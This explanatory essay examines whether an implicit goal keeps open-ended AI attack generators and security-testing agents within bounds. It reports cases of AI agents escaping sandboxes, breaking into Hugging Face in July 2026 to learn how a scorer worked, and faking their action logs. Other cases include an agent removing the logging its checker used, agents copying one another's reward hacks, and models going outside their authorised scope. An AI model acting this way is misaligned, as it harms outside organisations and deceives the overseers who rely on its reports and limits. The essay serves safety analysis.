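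None of the eleven regulated providers that answered CREST's question allowed AI to carry out testing activities by itself, but one commercial provider did. Sixty-eight percent of respondents ranked scope and operational control among the three biggest risks, and the same share named the confidentiality of client data. Most respondents also thought that a client should give explicit approval before AI is used for autonomous testing (62%) and before client information is sent to an outside AI service (92%).

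The benefits are harder to judge. Among the providers that use AI to imitate attackers, 86% reported more accurate and realistic tests, but they were judging their own services. CREST also warns that biases in a model or its training data can make different attackers look alike. This loss of diversity would defeat much of the purpose of threat-led testing, in which the client pays to find out how it would fare against a particular adversary.

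If a person must approve each of an agent's steps, the simulated attack slows down, and the client's security team gets more time to detect it than a real attacker using the same agent would allow. The client may then overestimate the speed of its defences. CREST recommends that testers record such changes to the test conditions and account for them when reporting how well the organisation withstood the attack.

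## Whether an implicit goal bounds the search

Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2025) write in *Safety is Essential for Responsible Open-Ended Systems*, an earlier version of their 2026 position paper, that open-ended AI explores "without being given an explicit goal". An open-ended attack generator therefore sounds like a contradiction, because people build attack generators to find failures.

Separating what the designers want from what they tell the system resolves most of the contradiction. Nobody told Rainbow Teaming to find a question about the ship in *Moby-Dick*, but it found one because its judge rewarded wrong answers and its grid had cells for the arts. An *implicit goal* is an aim that nobody states to the system but that its judge, categories, starting examples or training impose.

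If an implicit goal keeps the search within limits, a tester can give an agent broad instructions and leave it running. Otherwise, something else has to limit the search.

### Three levels of aims

*Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman, 2020) distinguishes three levels at which the aims of an open-ended search can differ. The *ideal objective* is what the experimenter wants, including things that seem too obvious to mention, such as nobody getting hurt. The *explicit incentives* are the pressures the algorithm applies. The *agent incentives* are whatever the agents produced by the search end up pursuing. The word "explicit" is a little misleading, because designers write these incentives into the algorithm without necessarily telling the system about them. Much of an implicit goal therefore belongs to the explicit incentives.

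A robot vacuum cleaner illustrates a gap between the first two levels. Its owner wants a clean floor but rewards it for the dirt it collects, so it punctures its own bag and collects the same dirt repeatedly. Ecoffet and colleagues use evolution to illustrate a gap involving the third level. The explicit incentive in evolution is to survive and reproduce. Hunger helped human ancestors do both, but in rich countries more people now die of obesity or drug addiction than of starvation.

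The levels apply to security testing roughly as follows.

| Level | Searching for trivia questions | Testing a server with an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal objective | Learn which kinds of question the target gets wrong | Learn how an attacker could get in, without damaging anything |
| Explicit incentives | The judge's verdicts and the empty cells in the grid | A point for opening a protected file |
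| Agent incentives | The attacker model's habits, such as repeating one trick | Whatever the agent pursues in practice, perhaps the point by any route |

Ecoffet and colleagues were considering searches that produce agents. Trivia questions have no incentives, so in the left-hand case the third level can only describe the attacker model. That level matters little if the system only samples from an unchanged model. It matters more if training changes the attacker, as happens in diversity loss, and most if the attacker acts over many steps.

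In an ordinary search, the explicit incentive is usually a direct translation of the ideal objective. In an open-ended search, according to Ecoffet and colleagues, it is more like a guess about which conditions will eventually produce something good. They compare the designer to the regulator of an economy and conclude that open-ended search may be harder to control. Attack generators fall somewhere in between, because counting a target's wrong answers is a fairly direct way to look for its mistakes, while rewarding novelty is a guess that unusual questions will lead to them.

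### The argument for relying on the goal

The case that an implicit goal bounds the search has four steps:

1. A security test needs something that tells success from failure.
2. That judge, together with the categories and starting examples, works as a goal.
3. The system keeps and builds on only what passes the judge.
4. The search therefore stays within the goal.

This argument is sensible for many systems. A search for trivia mistakes is very unlikely to lead to a break-in to a payroll system, because nothing in the search rewards that and the attacker model can only write questions. The second reason is probably more important, and it has nothing to do with the goal. The argument's last step is its main weakness, but the other steps need qualifying too.

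### Whether every test has a judge

Even tests that change a great deal have a fixed standard of failure. *OpenART* (2026) tests agents in environments that evolve during the test. Each scenario has a harmless task, an environment and a hidden "safety contract" that distinguishes safe from unsafe behaviour. The environment can change substantially, but the meaning of the task and the safety check stays the same.

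Even novelty search, which has no objective and rewards only difference, requires its designer to choose which differences count. *Agent Spaces* (2021) argues that the exploration and diversity novelty search achieves therefore depend on the practitioner's beliefs. *Systematic Derivation of Behaviour Characterisations in Evolutionary Robotics* (2014) supports this, citing several studies in which novelty search did poorly because the space of behaviours was vast or included dimensions unrelated to the task. Its own experiments, on three tasks for groups of robots, add an ordinary objective to counter the problem. The designer's choice of differences determines what counts as new, but a security tester also needs to distinguish failures from acceptable behaviour.

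The first step therefore holds, but it shows less than it seems to, because a tester can apply the judge after the search ends. Perez and colleagues' attacker model wrote its first half million questions without feedback, and a classifier then counted the questions that drew offensive replies as successes.

### How strongly the judge steers

The judge works more like a goal when its verdicts help choose the next attempt. CART, the Microsoft system, does this with a method called Thompson sampling. Suppose it has tested category r a total of n times and found f failures. When it follows up on weaknesses, it draws a random number for each category,

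θ ~ Beta(f + 1, n − f + 1),

and tests the category with the highest draw. The draws average (f + 1)/(n + 2). A category with eight failures in ten tests therefore averages 0.75, one with none in ten averages 0.08, and an untested one averages 0.5. The judge's verdicts pull the search towards known weaknesses, but categories with little evidence still get a chance.

In one 99-round run, CART spent the first 12 rounds trying each category once and found no failures. It found its first failure in round 13, and 58 of the 87 tests after round 12 went to the two weakest categories. Zhang and colleagues say the same loop could look for unsatisfactory answers instead of harmful ones if the judge's instructions were changed. They have not tested this, but the way the system chooses its tests makes it plausible.

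Starting examples seem to have less influence. In a 41-test run, CART had three collections of known test cases but used them for only four tests. It generated the other 37 from its categories, strategies and memory.

In an experiment by Zhang and colleagues, the choice of attacker model affected failure rates much more than the choice of judge. They tested seven models in both roles, in all 49 combinations, against the same target. The attacker accounted for 73.9% of the variation in failure rates, the judge for 5.6%, and the interaction between the two for the remaining 20.5%. Averaged over the judges, GPT-5.5 as attacker found failures in 58% of tests and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview in 13%. Each combination had only one run, so some of the variation may be chance, and a failure rate doesn't measure how many kinds of failure a search found. But if the judge were the whole goal, changing the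 attacker should not make this much difference. The attacker's own habits and abilities also limit the search, because the judge can only reward attacks that the attacker tries.

The wording of instructions also has an effect. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) adapted instructions from five real red-teaming exercises to three kinds of harm, each described at three levels of detail. They gave the resulting 45 sets of instructions to the same attacker model and collected 100 attacks per set against each of five targets, for a total of 22,500.

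More specific instructions did not reliably produce more successes. For psychological harm, the success rate was 20.7% with the broadest description, 16.0% with the middle one and 22.7% with the most specific. For harm to people's autonomy, it fell from 19.2% to 15.3% as the description became more specific. Instructions that defined the harm succeeded less often (15.1%) than those that didn't (18.7%). Feffer and colleagues suggest that definitions may trigger refusals, but they did not test the same exercise with and without definitions, so other differences between the five original exercises could explain the gap.

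Changing the kind of harm attackers were told to look for shifted the odds of success by a factor of about 1.24 on average, compared with 1.31 for changing the target model. Feffer and colleagues conclude that instructions "implicitly bound" the harms a test can find. The experiment shows that instructions influence how often attacks succeed, but not that they bound what a test can find, because success rates don't show whether an attacker told to look for one kind of harm also found others.

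### A judge that can be fooled

The judge directs the search toward whatever the judge accepts, which may differ from what the tester wants. Rainbow Teaming's designers discovered this when they guided the search with a safety classifier's scores. *AI Finds A Way* (2026), which retells the episode, reports that some prompts fooled the classifier as well as the target. The search could therefore exploit the gap between automatic and human judges.

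*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) distinguishes two ways for an attack method to exploit a judge's errors. The method may learn to produce them by using the judge's signal, or it may benefit from them without using that signal if it tries enough responses. Suppose a judge wrongly flags 2% of harmless responses. If an attack collects 100 harmless responses to a question, the chance that the judge flags at least one is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%. If that happens, the attack counts as a success even though the target did nothing wrong.

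*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a system that rewrote an AI model's instructions to get better scores from a judge. The judge weighted certain keywords heavily, so the system had the model start every explanation with stock phrases full of them. This raised the scores without improving the explanations. Testing on a small sample also made the judge look more reliable than it was. It agreed exactly with human labels 80% of the time on the 15 directories used to tune it, but only 51.9% on the full set of 54 repositories.

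More serious cases involve systems that can change how they are checked. *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) describes an open-ended search in which a coding agent modifies its own code. In one experiment, the researchers tried to stop the agent from falsely claiming to have used tools. They hid the checking program from the agent and told it not to change the markers that recorded tool use. One version of the agent removed the logging of those markers anyway, so the checker could no longer detect false claims and gave it a high score even though it hadn't solved the problem. Another version earned its high score by making real progress.

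Search doesn't always find a judge's flaws. Padmakumar and colleagues saw no significant exploitation of the judge when they trained their general-purpose attacker with detailed instructions and many different tests of success. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) describes models trained against judges with known weaknesses. One judge accepted any answer, right or wrong, that lacked the usual box around the final result. A model started exploiting this after the judge had accepted about 300 such answers, but only if the researchers had seeded its earlier training. An unseeded model wrote five such answers in 76,800 attempts and never learned to exploit the flaw. A flaw is harmless in practice if the search doesn't reach it, but an open-ended search is meant to find unusual attacks, and a tester who rewards novelty makes it more likely to do so.

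### Failures that nobody listed

Categories can also make the goal narrower than the tester intended. If a grid has no row for arithmetic mistakes, the search may cause many of them and record them under other headings, or not at all. Feffer and colleagues point out that a test cannot show that a system is free of harms that the test's instructions didn't cover.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) applies this standard to AI companies. It gave one company's framework a score of 10% for its internal open-ended red teaming. The company said it tested for speculative risks, but it looked for them within categories such as harmful or biased outputs. The assessment doesn't count this as open-ended exploration, because the testers were not free to discover a new area of risk.

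A goal that bounds the search in this way is a weak safeguard. Missing categories make the test less useful by limiting what it reports, but they do little to stop an agent from doing something that fits no category.

### What the system keeps

The third step of the argument is false if taken literally. Rainbow Teaming stored some failed questions, and *T-MAP*'s attacker reads the records of failed attempts. CART saves every result and is less likely to return to a category after it produces a harmless response. Training also uses failures.

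In most of these systems, attempts that pass have more influence on what the search tries next, but this doesn't keep the search near its starting point. For example, a series of a hundred questions, each a small variation on the last, can move from baking to nuclear physics.

Ecoffet and colleagues suggest a way to measure how much the outcome of a search might vary. Researchers could run the search for a fixed time, make several copies and continue each with different random choices. The more similar the copies' outcomes, the better the incentives would seem to predict them. They propose this for open-ended search in general and report no results.

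### Kept, tried and done

Even if the system kept only what passed, the fourth step would not follow, because what a system keeps, what it tries, and what its attempts do to the world are different things.

Suppose an agent searches for a way into a practice server, and the judge accepts only attempts that open a certain file. The agent enters several wrong passwords and locks an account. The judge correctly marks this as a failure and the system discards the attempt, but the account stays locked.

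| | What the system keeps | What it tries | What it does to the world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge applied after the search | Limits it | No effect | No effect |
| Judge that guides the search | Limits or ranks it | Makes some attempts rarer | Affects it only through what the system tries |
| Categories and instructions | Limit it | Limit it if the attacker model follows them | Affect it only through what the system tries |

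The difference is minor for a search that only writes trivia questions, since a question the judge rejects does no harm. It matters more when an attempt can change something. If each attempt has a one in 1,000 chance of damaging a system, the chance of at least one accident in 1,000 attempts is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. Discarding every harmful attempt afterwards doesn't change that figure. Penalising such attempts can make a second accident less likely, but an agent that doesn't already know what to avoid has to cause the first accident before it can learn from it.

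Ecoffet and colleagues call the underlying problem *selective discovery*, which means finding good solutions without ever evaluating catastrophic ones. They propose two benchmarks. In the first, a search would have to fill a list of desirable cells in an archive with high-scoring solutions, without discovering any for a list of undesirable cells. In the second, novelty search would have to find as many new robot behaviours as possible without ever testing one that crashes into a wall. Both would measure what the search tries, whereas an ordinary archive shows only the solutions the search keeps. They left open how often such avoidance is possible and how much it would hinder the search.

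Hughes and colleagues see a possible answer in *safe exploration*, a field that studies how a learning system can try new actions while avoiding dangerous ones. They describe open-ended search as an especially aggressive form of exploration, so they hope similar methods, including penalties for large side effects, will help, but they do not test this. They also say that nobody knows how to direct an open-ended system effectively towards an objective while keeping it open-ended.

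They argue that the danger is greater when a system acts immediately on what it discovers. In 2024 they described leading open-ended systems as operating in narrow simulations. Ecoffet and colleagues had considered open-ended search in the real world too expensive to be practical, and thought many near-term risks would come from unexpected failures when agents moved from simulation to reality. Neither description now fits security agents, which search by running commands on working machines, where trying an action often means carrying it out. Some of these agents have reached systems outside their tests.

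### An agent with a different aim

Besides failing to bound the search, an implicit goal can lead an agent outside the intended scope. The tester wants to find weaknesses in the target, but the score depends on the judge, so the easiest way to get a high score may not involve the target at all.

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* gives an example from early benchmark runs without a sandbox. The agents could read files, and their workspaces contained stored results from earlier evaluations. The paper describes what happened as "reading the answer key". An agent that does this is still following the explicit incentive. The ideal objective, which includes solving the problem honestly, doesn't affect the agent unless somebody has built it into the incentives or the agent already shares it.

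This reverses the fourth step of the argument. If the answers or the scoring program are outside the area the owner agreed to have tested, an agent that wants more strongly to succeed has more reason to leave that area. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face tests this possibility on a much larger scale.

A well-trained agent may have aims of its own that keep it in bounds, such as a reluctance to touch other people's systems. These aims can be safer than the incentives it is explicitly given. Ecoffet and colleagues make a similar point about people, who have used reason to pursue things that evolution did not select for, like justice and art. They think it may even be desirable for agents to go beyond the incentives that produced them. But a tester who counts on an agent's own aims to bound the search is relying on its training, since the judge and categories contribute nothing to those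 aims.

### Whether novelty makes a search unpredictable

Sheth and colleagues have a more general reason to doubt that any implicit goal can make an open-ended search safe. They argue that such a search is unpredictable by definition. Under Hughes and colleagues' condition for novelty, artifacts that are harder to predict must keep coming. If p(t, T) is the probability that an observer who stopped learning at time t assigned to the artifact that appears at time T, Sheth and colleagues infer that for every T > t there is a T′ > T such that

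E[p(t, T′)] < E[p(t, T)].

A system that makes scientific discoveries might therefore produce a dangerous virus that nobody could have foreseen when it started.

The inequality needs an extra assumption, because a higher average loss does not always mean a lower average probability. For example, an observer might give one artifact a probability of 0.5 every time, and another 0.99 half the time and 0.05 the other half. If the loss is −log p, the second artifact has both a higher average probability (0.52) and a higher average loss. The main point still holds, because the rising loss already means that the observer's predictions get worse.

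The larger difficulty is that an unpredictable artifact can still be safe. A reader may be less and less able to guess the next trivia question and still be certain that it will be a trivia question. Since the observer chooses which differences count, a search can be endlessly surprising in its wording or tactics and completely predictable in the systems it touches. But something other than the pursuit of novelty has to limit which systems those are. The argument that unpredictability makes a search unsafe is strongest where nobody can list the dangerous outcomes in advance.

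Sheth and colleagues contrast open-ended AI with ordinary reinforcement learning, in which knowing the reward helps people predict what an agent will do. Most attack generators have a judge's score, which makes them partly predictable in the same way. Sheth and colleagues also note that designers may create implicit incentives by structuring a search to favour results they value. They say this can fail if the designers build the wrong values into the structure, or if the system comes to pursue something other than what the structure rewards. The system's aims may also change as it evolves, so an initial safety check can go out of date, and components that are each safe may behave badly together.

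They reason from definitions, analogies and earlier studies, and report no experiments of their own. The deleted markers in the Darwin Gödel Machine are experimental evidence that a structured search can score well without doing what its designers wanted. Evidence that a system's aims drift over a long attack search is harder to find.

Ecoffet and colleagues discuss natural examples that support different conclusions. Breeders have produced tame foxes in about 30 generations, which suggests that people can redirect the products of an open-ended process. But the cane toads released in Australia to control a problem did great ecological damage without solving it. Ecoffet and colleagues say they have few confident recommendations.

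### Open-ended search as a defence

Another view is that open-ended search mainly helps robustness, because it finds weaknesses before attackers do and produces examples for fixing them. Rainbow Teaming provides evidence for this. Retraining a model on its archive made the model much more resistant, though a new search still found weaknesses. Hughes and colleagues make a broader claim, so far supported only by argument, that humanity will need open-ended discovery to manage the risks of superhuman AI.

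Sheth and colleagues agree with much of this. They recommend using open-ended AI to red team other models and suggest an open-ended overseer could evolve alongside the system it monitors. They also call for testing the open-ended systems themselves. The two positions are compatible because the benefit for robustness comes from the attacks a search keeps, while much of the risk comes from what it does to find them.

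Sheth and colleagues also consider three objections to their call for safeguards: too much caution could hold back progress, present systems may be too weak to do great harm, and control may be impossible. They accept that putting safety first might slow development but think designers should build safeguards in before harm occurs. The second objection is less convincing for security agents now that AISI has watched two models take over a hardened network. To the third, Sheth and colleagues reply that rules can prevent some failures even though they cannot cover every unsafe behaviour. A rule removes part of the search space, and the system can still search the rest in an open-ended way.

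## The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of AI agents when the agents escaped from their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had told them to attack it. The agents had a definite goal, a judge and written rules, so the case tests the argument that a goal keeps a search within bounds.

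Two detailed accounts appeared on 26 August. OpenAI published its account in a technical report and in a summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The other account, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), examined what the agents did and why. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models independently of their developers, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

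### The task and its rules

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 tasks. Each task names a program and a vulnerability in it, and the agent has to use that vulnerability to retrieve hidden data called a flag. The instructions said that the agent should use only the specified vulnerability and would fail if it used any other approach. The agents worked in sandboxes that were supposed to keep them off the internet and apart from one another. OpenAI had turned off the safeguards that normally block dangerous hacking to measure the most its models could do.

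The benchmark's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the tasks have no solution because the program cannot be exploited through the specified vulnerability. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the tasks.

About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. OpenAI had trained it to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available.

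### From a request for help to an attack

OpenAI restarted its cybersecurity evaluations on 7 July after fixing a security problem, and launched tens of thousands of agents. Some got past their isolation and worked out the correct flags without solving their tasks.

On the evening of 8 July, an agent with an impossible task left a request for help where other agents could read it. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents were exchanging messages. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 had used this improvised message board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files. The attack on Hugging Face's servers began on 11 July, and about 700 agents took part. Of the 533 that had been on the board for at least four hours beforehand, more than 90% joined the attack, though some perhaps only briefly.

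Many of the agents stopped running early on 12 July, for reasons Wijk and colleagues could not establish. Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day. By then, according to OpenAI, agents had run code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported unauthorised access to some internal datasets and credentials but no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets. OpenAI did not connect its own agents to the intrusion until 20 July.

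### What the agents were after

The agents had read the published paper about ExploitGym and believed that the scorer would check the record of their actions and reject any flag they had not captured through the specified vulnerability. They therefore hoped to find clues at Hugging Face about how the scorer worked, so that they could fool it. Wijk and colleagues conclude that this was a more important motive than stealing answers.

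They had an AI model label the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons, and these were among the most common.

| Reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Exploring in case something useful turned up | 44 |
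| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

When the model assigned each agent one main motive, it labeled about 60% as trying to understand the scorer and about 30% as looking for solutions or records. The investigators didn't have time to check these labels closely, and the two motives overlap, since an agent might study old records to learn how the scorer had treated them.

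OpenAI emphasizes the search for answers more. Its first statement, on 21 July, described the models as "hyperfocused on finding a solution". In August it still called looking up solutions a primary driver, but added that many agents were still attacking days after they had found the correct flag, because of their ideas about the scorer.

Those ideas were wrong, because OpenAI's version of the scorer checked only the flag. The agents could have passed by submitting the flags they already had. Instead they attacked a company to get around a check that did not exist, which did not raise their score. A judge's verdicts can steer a search only if they arrive while it is running. These agents would get none until they had finished, so they acted on their own theory of how the judge worked. The rule about using only the specified vulnerability did not restrain them either. It came with a warning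 about failing, and agents treated it as another part of the scoring to get around.

### Whether they knew, and whom they told

Wijk and colleagues checked between 10 and 30 transcripts for signs that the agents had misunderstood the task. They found no agent that had concluded that attacking Hugging Face was part of the assignment, and agents often described what they were doing as unintended. One agent noted that the user had authorised only the target server. Another acknowledged that the attack was out of scope but decided to continue, giving the reason "task impossible, peers doing it".

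A few agents recognised ethical limits and kept to them, some even while using systems they had broken into. One refused to take part in what it called malicious activity. Another kept using stolen credentials but decided not to reboot or delete Hugging Face's machines. A third considered emailing a dataset's owner to ask for access, but first asked the other agents for consent. It dropped the plan after one objected that this would be social engineering (manipulating a person to get into a system).

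No agent warned a person. A search of all the roughly 1,300 transcripts found only three to six agents that considered it. Some decided that reporting was not their task, and others saw no way to reach anyone and didn't look for one. Some raised their concerns with other agents on the message board instead.

Many agents also tried to falsify the records of their own actions, and about 7% of the transcripts contained faked entries. The faked entries that investigators found were small, obvious tests, and the agents said they aimed to deceive the scorer rather than people. A tester who relies on an agent's log to check that it stayed in scope would still have reason to worry.

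### The investigation and its critics

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI over three visits and looked almost entirely at events from 7 to 13 July. Their agreement with OpenAI excluded how the behaviour arose in training, the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems, and whether the company's safeguards were adequate.

The transcripts were too long for three people to read, so agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, did most of the analysis. The model made errors that the investigators did not notice for some time, and it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. The investigators say they cannot rule out that it deliberately misled them.

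The figures for scale are more reliable than those for motive. The investigators traced a random sample of 100 messages and estimated that the agents in their transcripts were responsible for well over 95% of the activity on the board. They could make this estimate only because OpenAI gave them far more data on their third visit. Before then, they had about 285 transcripts, which covered roughly 30% of the activity related to the attack, and they discovered the faked entries only once they had the fuller set.

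OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report except the general terms of the work, and it limited them to thirty verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning. They took no payment but used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models. They say OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where the report notes it.

A commenter on the forum LessWrong argued that *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* was not truly independent, because METR and Redwood need OpenAI's goodwill to investigate future incidents. The commenter praised the investigators and blamed OpenAI's terms. Wijk and colleagues partly concede the point, saying that their worry about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in influenced some of their judgement calls, but they stand by their conclusions. Such a bias would probably favour OpenAI, so it gives little reason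 to doubt the most damaging findings, such as the agents' failure to warn anyone.

In *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) criticized OpenAI's own report for containing little reflection on the company's decisions and safety culture.

### Driven out or let out

One explanation of the break-in is that pursuing a score led the agents to exceed their permitted limits. The 198 unsolved tasks made up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as any other. Some of that difference may be due to working time rather than the lack of a permitted solution, since OpenAI also found that agents were more likely to join the board the longer they could work.

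Training had already encouraged this behaviour. OpenAI found that agents probed systems outside their tasks increasingly often during a training run that contributed to the research model. Some earned rewards by doing so, which made the behaviour more likely in future.

But many of these agents did not act only for their own scores. They shared discoveries that did not help with their own tasks, and some gave up their remaining chance of passing to run an experiment for the others, although several thought that chance was already close to zero. In Ecoffet and colleagues' terms, OpenAI's ideal objective was to measure skill and the explicit incentive was a correct flag, but many agents ended up pursuing the group's success.

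The other explanation is that some limits were missing and others were too weak to contain the agents. OpenAI had several warnings. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using an earlier message board and also saw cases of forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert that responders traced to an ExploitGym run, but the on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to be stopped. After the agents' activity caused an outage on 4 July, OpenAI closed some of the gaps and resumed testing three days later. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as warnings that the company missed or failed to act on.

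OpenAI also had monitors that read its models' reasoning, but it did not run them on these evaluations. It says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. However, OpenAI improved its monitors using what it learned from the incident, so the version available in July might have done worse. California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *California sues OpenAI* (2026).

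OpenAI calls the incident an "outlier scenario" in which impossible tasks, persistent models and messages from other agents happened to coincide. That description is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's own timeline, in which agents had been leaving one another messages and getting onto the internet during training since May.

The most useful evidence for weighing the two explanations comes from a later OpenAI test of how often a model compromised systems outside its task during ExploitGym evaluations. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model had the instructions and harness that OpenAI uses in its products. The benchmark was the same, so the goal alone does not determine whether agents stay within their task. The result is preliminary, though, and doesn't separate the effect of the instructions from that of the harness. The test may also have used a different model, since OpenAI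 stopped running the research model on 25 July.

A hundredfold reduction would still not be a bound, because it would leave seven of the 700 agents. In July it took only one agent to find working credentials and share them with the rest.

The two explanations are compatible. The agents tried to get out largely because they were pursuing a passing score, and they succeeded because the limits on them were weak. Better isolation or monitoring might have stopped them even if they had the same goal. But the goal itself did not restrain them, and it gave them a reason to look elsewhere when they could not reach it by the permitted route.

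### How cheating spreads

It is hard to tell from the incident how much the agents influenced one another, because most of those that found the message board already had a reason to cheat. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied this influence in 17 experiments with six leading models and about 20,000 agents. In the first experiment, agents had to solve programming problems in which one of the tests was faulty. They could submit correct code that failed the faulty test, report the fault, or cheat by writing code to pass it, which the instructions forbade.

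Only 7% of agents cheated when working alone. Vaid then put agents in teams of 4 or 16 and gave them a file showing what each teammate had submitted in the previous round and whether it had been accepted. In the first round, 33% cheated (133 of 408), even though the file was still empty. Vaid found that the increase came from one sentence in the teams' instructions, which told agents that their code would be accepted if it passed the tests they could see. With that sentence and an empty file, 30 of 68 agents working alone cheated.

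Seeing another agent cheat had an even larger effect. Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. Showing them that the cheat had been rejected did little to prevent cheating. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

Writing code to satisfy a faulty test is a much smaller offence than breaking into a company, so these rates don't apply to the July attack. But they make it more plausible that "peers doing it" was a cause of the agents' behaviour and not just an excuse. They also suggest that testing agents one at a time can badly underestimate how often a group will break the rules.

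### A test with a definite target

The break-in was only partly an open-ended search. Each agent had a very narrow objective, with one program to attack, one vulnerability to use and one flag to find. The search broadened only after the agents got stuck, when many began collecting any access or information that might help the group.

An agent told to find any weakness it can might behave better when one approach proves impossible, because it could look for a different weakness or report that it had found none, instead of having to choose between cheating and failing. But its instructions would give it less information about where the test ends. The ExploitGym agents could recognise Hugging Face as out of scope because their instructions named a single target. If the instructions ask for weaknesses of any kind, the owner has to specify separately which systems the agent may touch.

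## Limits set from outside the search

A system's owner can limit a test without relying on what the attacker model pursues or what the judge rewards. Some limits restrict what the search can try, some restrict what its actions can affect, and others restrict only which results the tester keeps or shares.

| Limit | What it restricts | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Permission and scope | Systems and actions the tester may use | Whatever an agent does regardless |
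| Isolation | Systems that an action can reach | Damage inside the test environment |
| Budget for time, money or attempts | How much the search tries | How much harm one attempt can do |
| Human approval | Actions that someone has marked as risky | Risky actions that look routine |
| Off switch | Actions after the stop | Actions before it |
| Risk threshold | Attempts, or only stored results if the check comes afterwards | Attempts whose risk the estimate understates |
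| Private storage | Who can reuse the attacks | What the search does to find them |

### Permission and scope

Penetration testers and their client write the scope into a document called the rules of engagement. It usually lists the systems the testers may attack and those they must leave alone, the hours and techniques the client allows, and whom to call if something breaks.

OpenAI's *Red teaming*, the documentation for a testing service the company offers to businesses, tells customers to submit only assets "that you own or are expressly authorized to test". Customers also need OpenAI's written permission before using the service to look for weaknesses in third-party code, including open-source code. The rule may mention open-source code because an attack that works on it threatens everyone who runs it, even though anyone may read the code. These conditions restrict what goes into the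 search, but they depend on customers' honesty unless OpenAI also checks who owns what they submit.

A test's scope has to cover people too. Testers can clone a voice or fake a video with AI to see whether staff verify a caller's identity. According to CREST's survey report, as Pogorelec describes it, such impersonation needs its own justification and authorisation, with safeguards that match the possible harm to the people targeted.

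Human testers who go outside the agreed scope risk losing the contract or being prosecuted. An AI agent faces neither risk, so the scope is only part of its instructions unless something else enforces it.

### How well agents keep to their scope

In the AISI exercise where agents acted against real people and organisations, the instructions named the networks the agents could attack and several systems they could not, according to OpenAI (2026), whose GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the seven models tested. AISI gave the agents live internet access so that they could download tools as a human attacker would, but did not tell them what else they could do with it. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports 19 actions outside this scope, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. In one case, GPT-5.6 Sol reused an access token that another company's agent had left in public. AISI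 judged that neither of the model's two actions was necessary to complete the task.

AISI's technical report, quoted in Schneier on Security's *Harvard’s Schneier Praises UK AISI’s Evaluation of Frontier AI’s Cyber Capabilities* (2026), concludes that clearer instructions might have prevented the behaviour. AISI later tested something close to this on GPT-6 Astra, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives the results. The model faced a difficult security challenge that earlier attempts had failed to solve, and internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Other AI models simulated every response, so GPT-6 Astra could not reach anything real. AISI counted how often it attacked open-source projects outside the exercise.

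| Instructions | Runs with an attack outside the scope | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No mention of whether the internet was in scope | 60 of 499 | 12% |
| Internet access more explicitly ruled out | 2 of 500 | 0.4% |

A clearer scope therefore cut violations about thirtyfold, which is the best evidence so far that a scope is worth writing carefully. But a clear scope does not prevent every violation. At a rate of 0.4% per agent, a tester who runs 200 agents has a 55% chance of at least one violation (1 − 0.996²⁰⁰).

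The model often reasoned about the scope before going beyond it, so the violations were not simply oversights. It also often considered that the environment might be simulated, and sometimes spotted inaccuracies that gave the simulation away. If it attacks only targets that it correctly believes are fake, the test is much weaker evidence of how it would behave on a real network. AISI doesn't know how much this belief affected the model's behaviour. It notes that in earlier incidents, models from other companies had wrongly described parts of their environment as simulated before going out of scope.

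*GPT‑6 Cyber*, an OpenAI announcement from 5 November 2026, presents a model trained to find and confirm weaknesses while staying within the scope that researchers set. Such training is valuable, but it puts the limit inside the agent, so an owner still needs protection for cases where that limit fails.

### Isolation

Isolation makes forbidden systems unreachable, so it can work even on an agent that ignores its instructions. AISI's agents used an internet connection that AISI had deliberately left open, rather than breaking out of their sandboxes.

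OpenAI reports that Irregular told the agents they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake gave them access. In one exercise, the fictional target happened to have the same name as a real website. A model attacked the real site, mistaking it for part of the exercise, and then used credentials it found there. Even an agent determined to stay within its scope could have done the same, because it had false information about where the test ended. Irregular's failure was mainly one of isolation, while AISI's was mainly one of instructions, and neither limit could fully replace the other.

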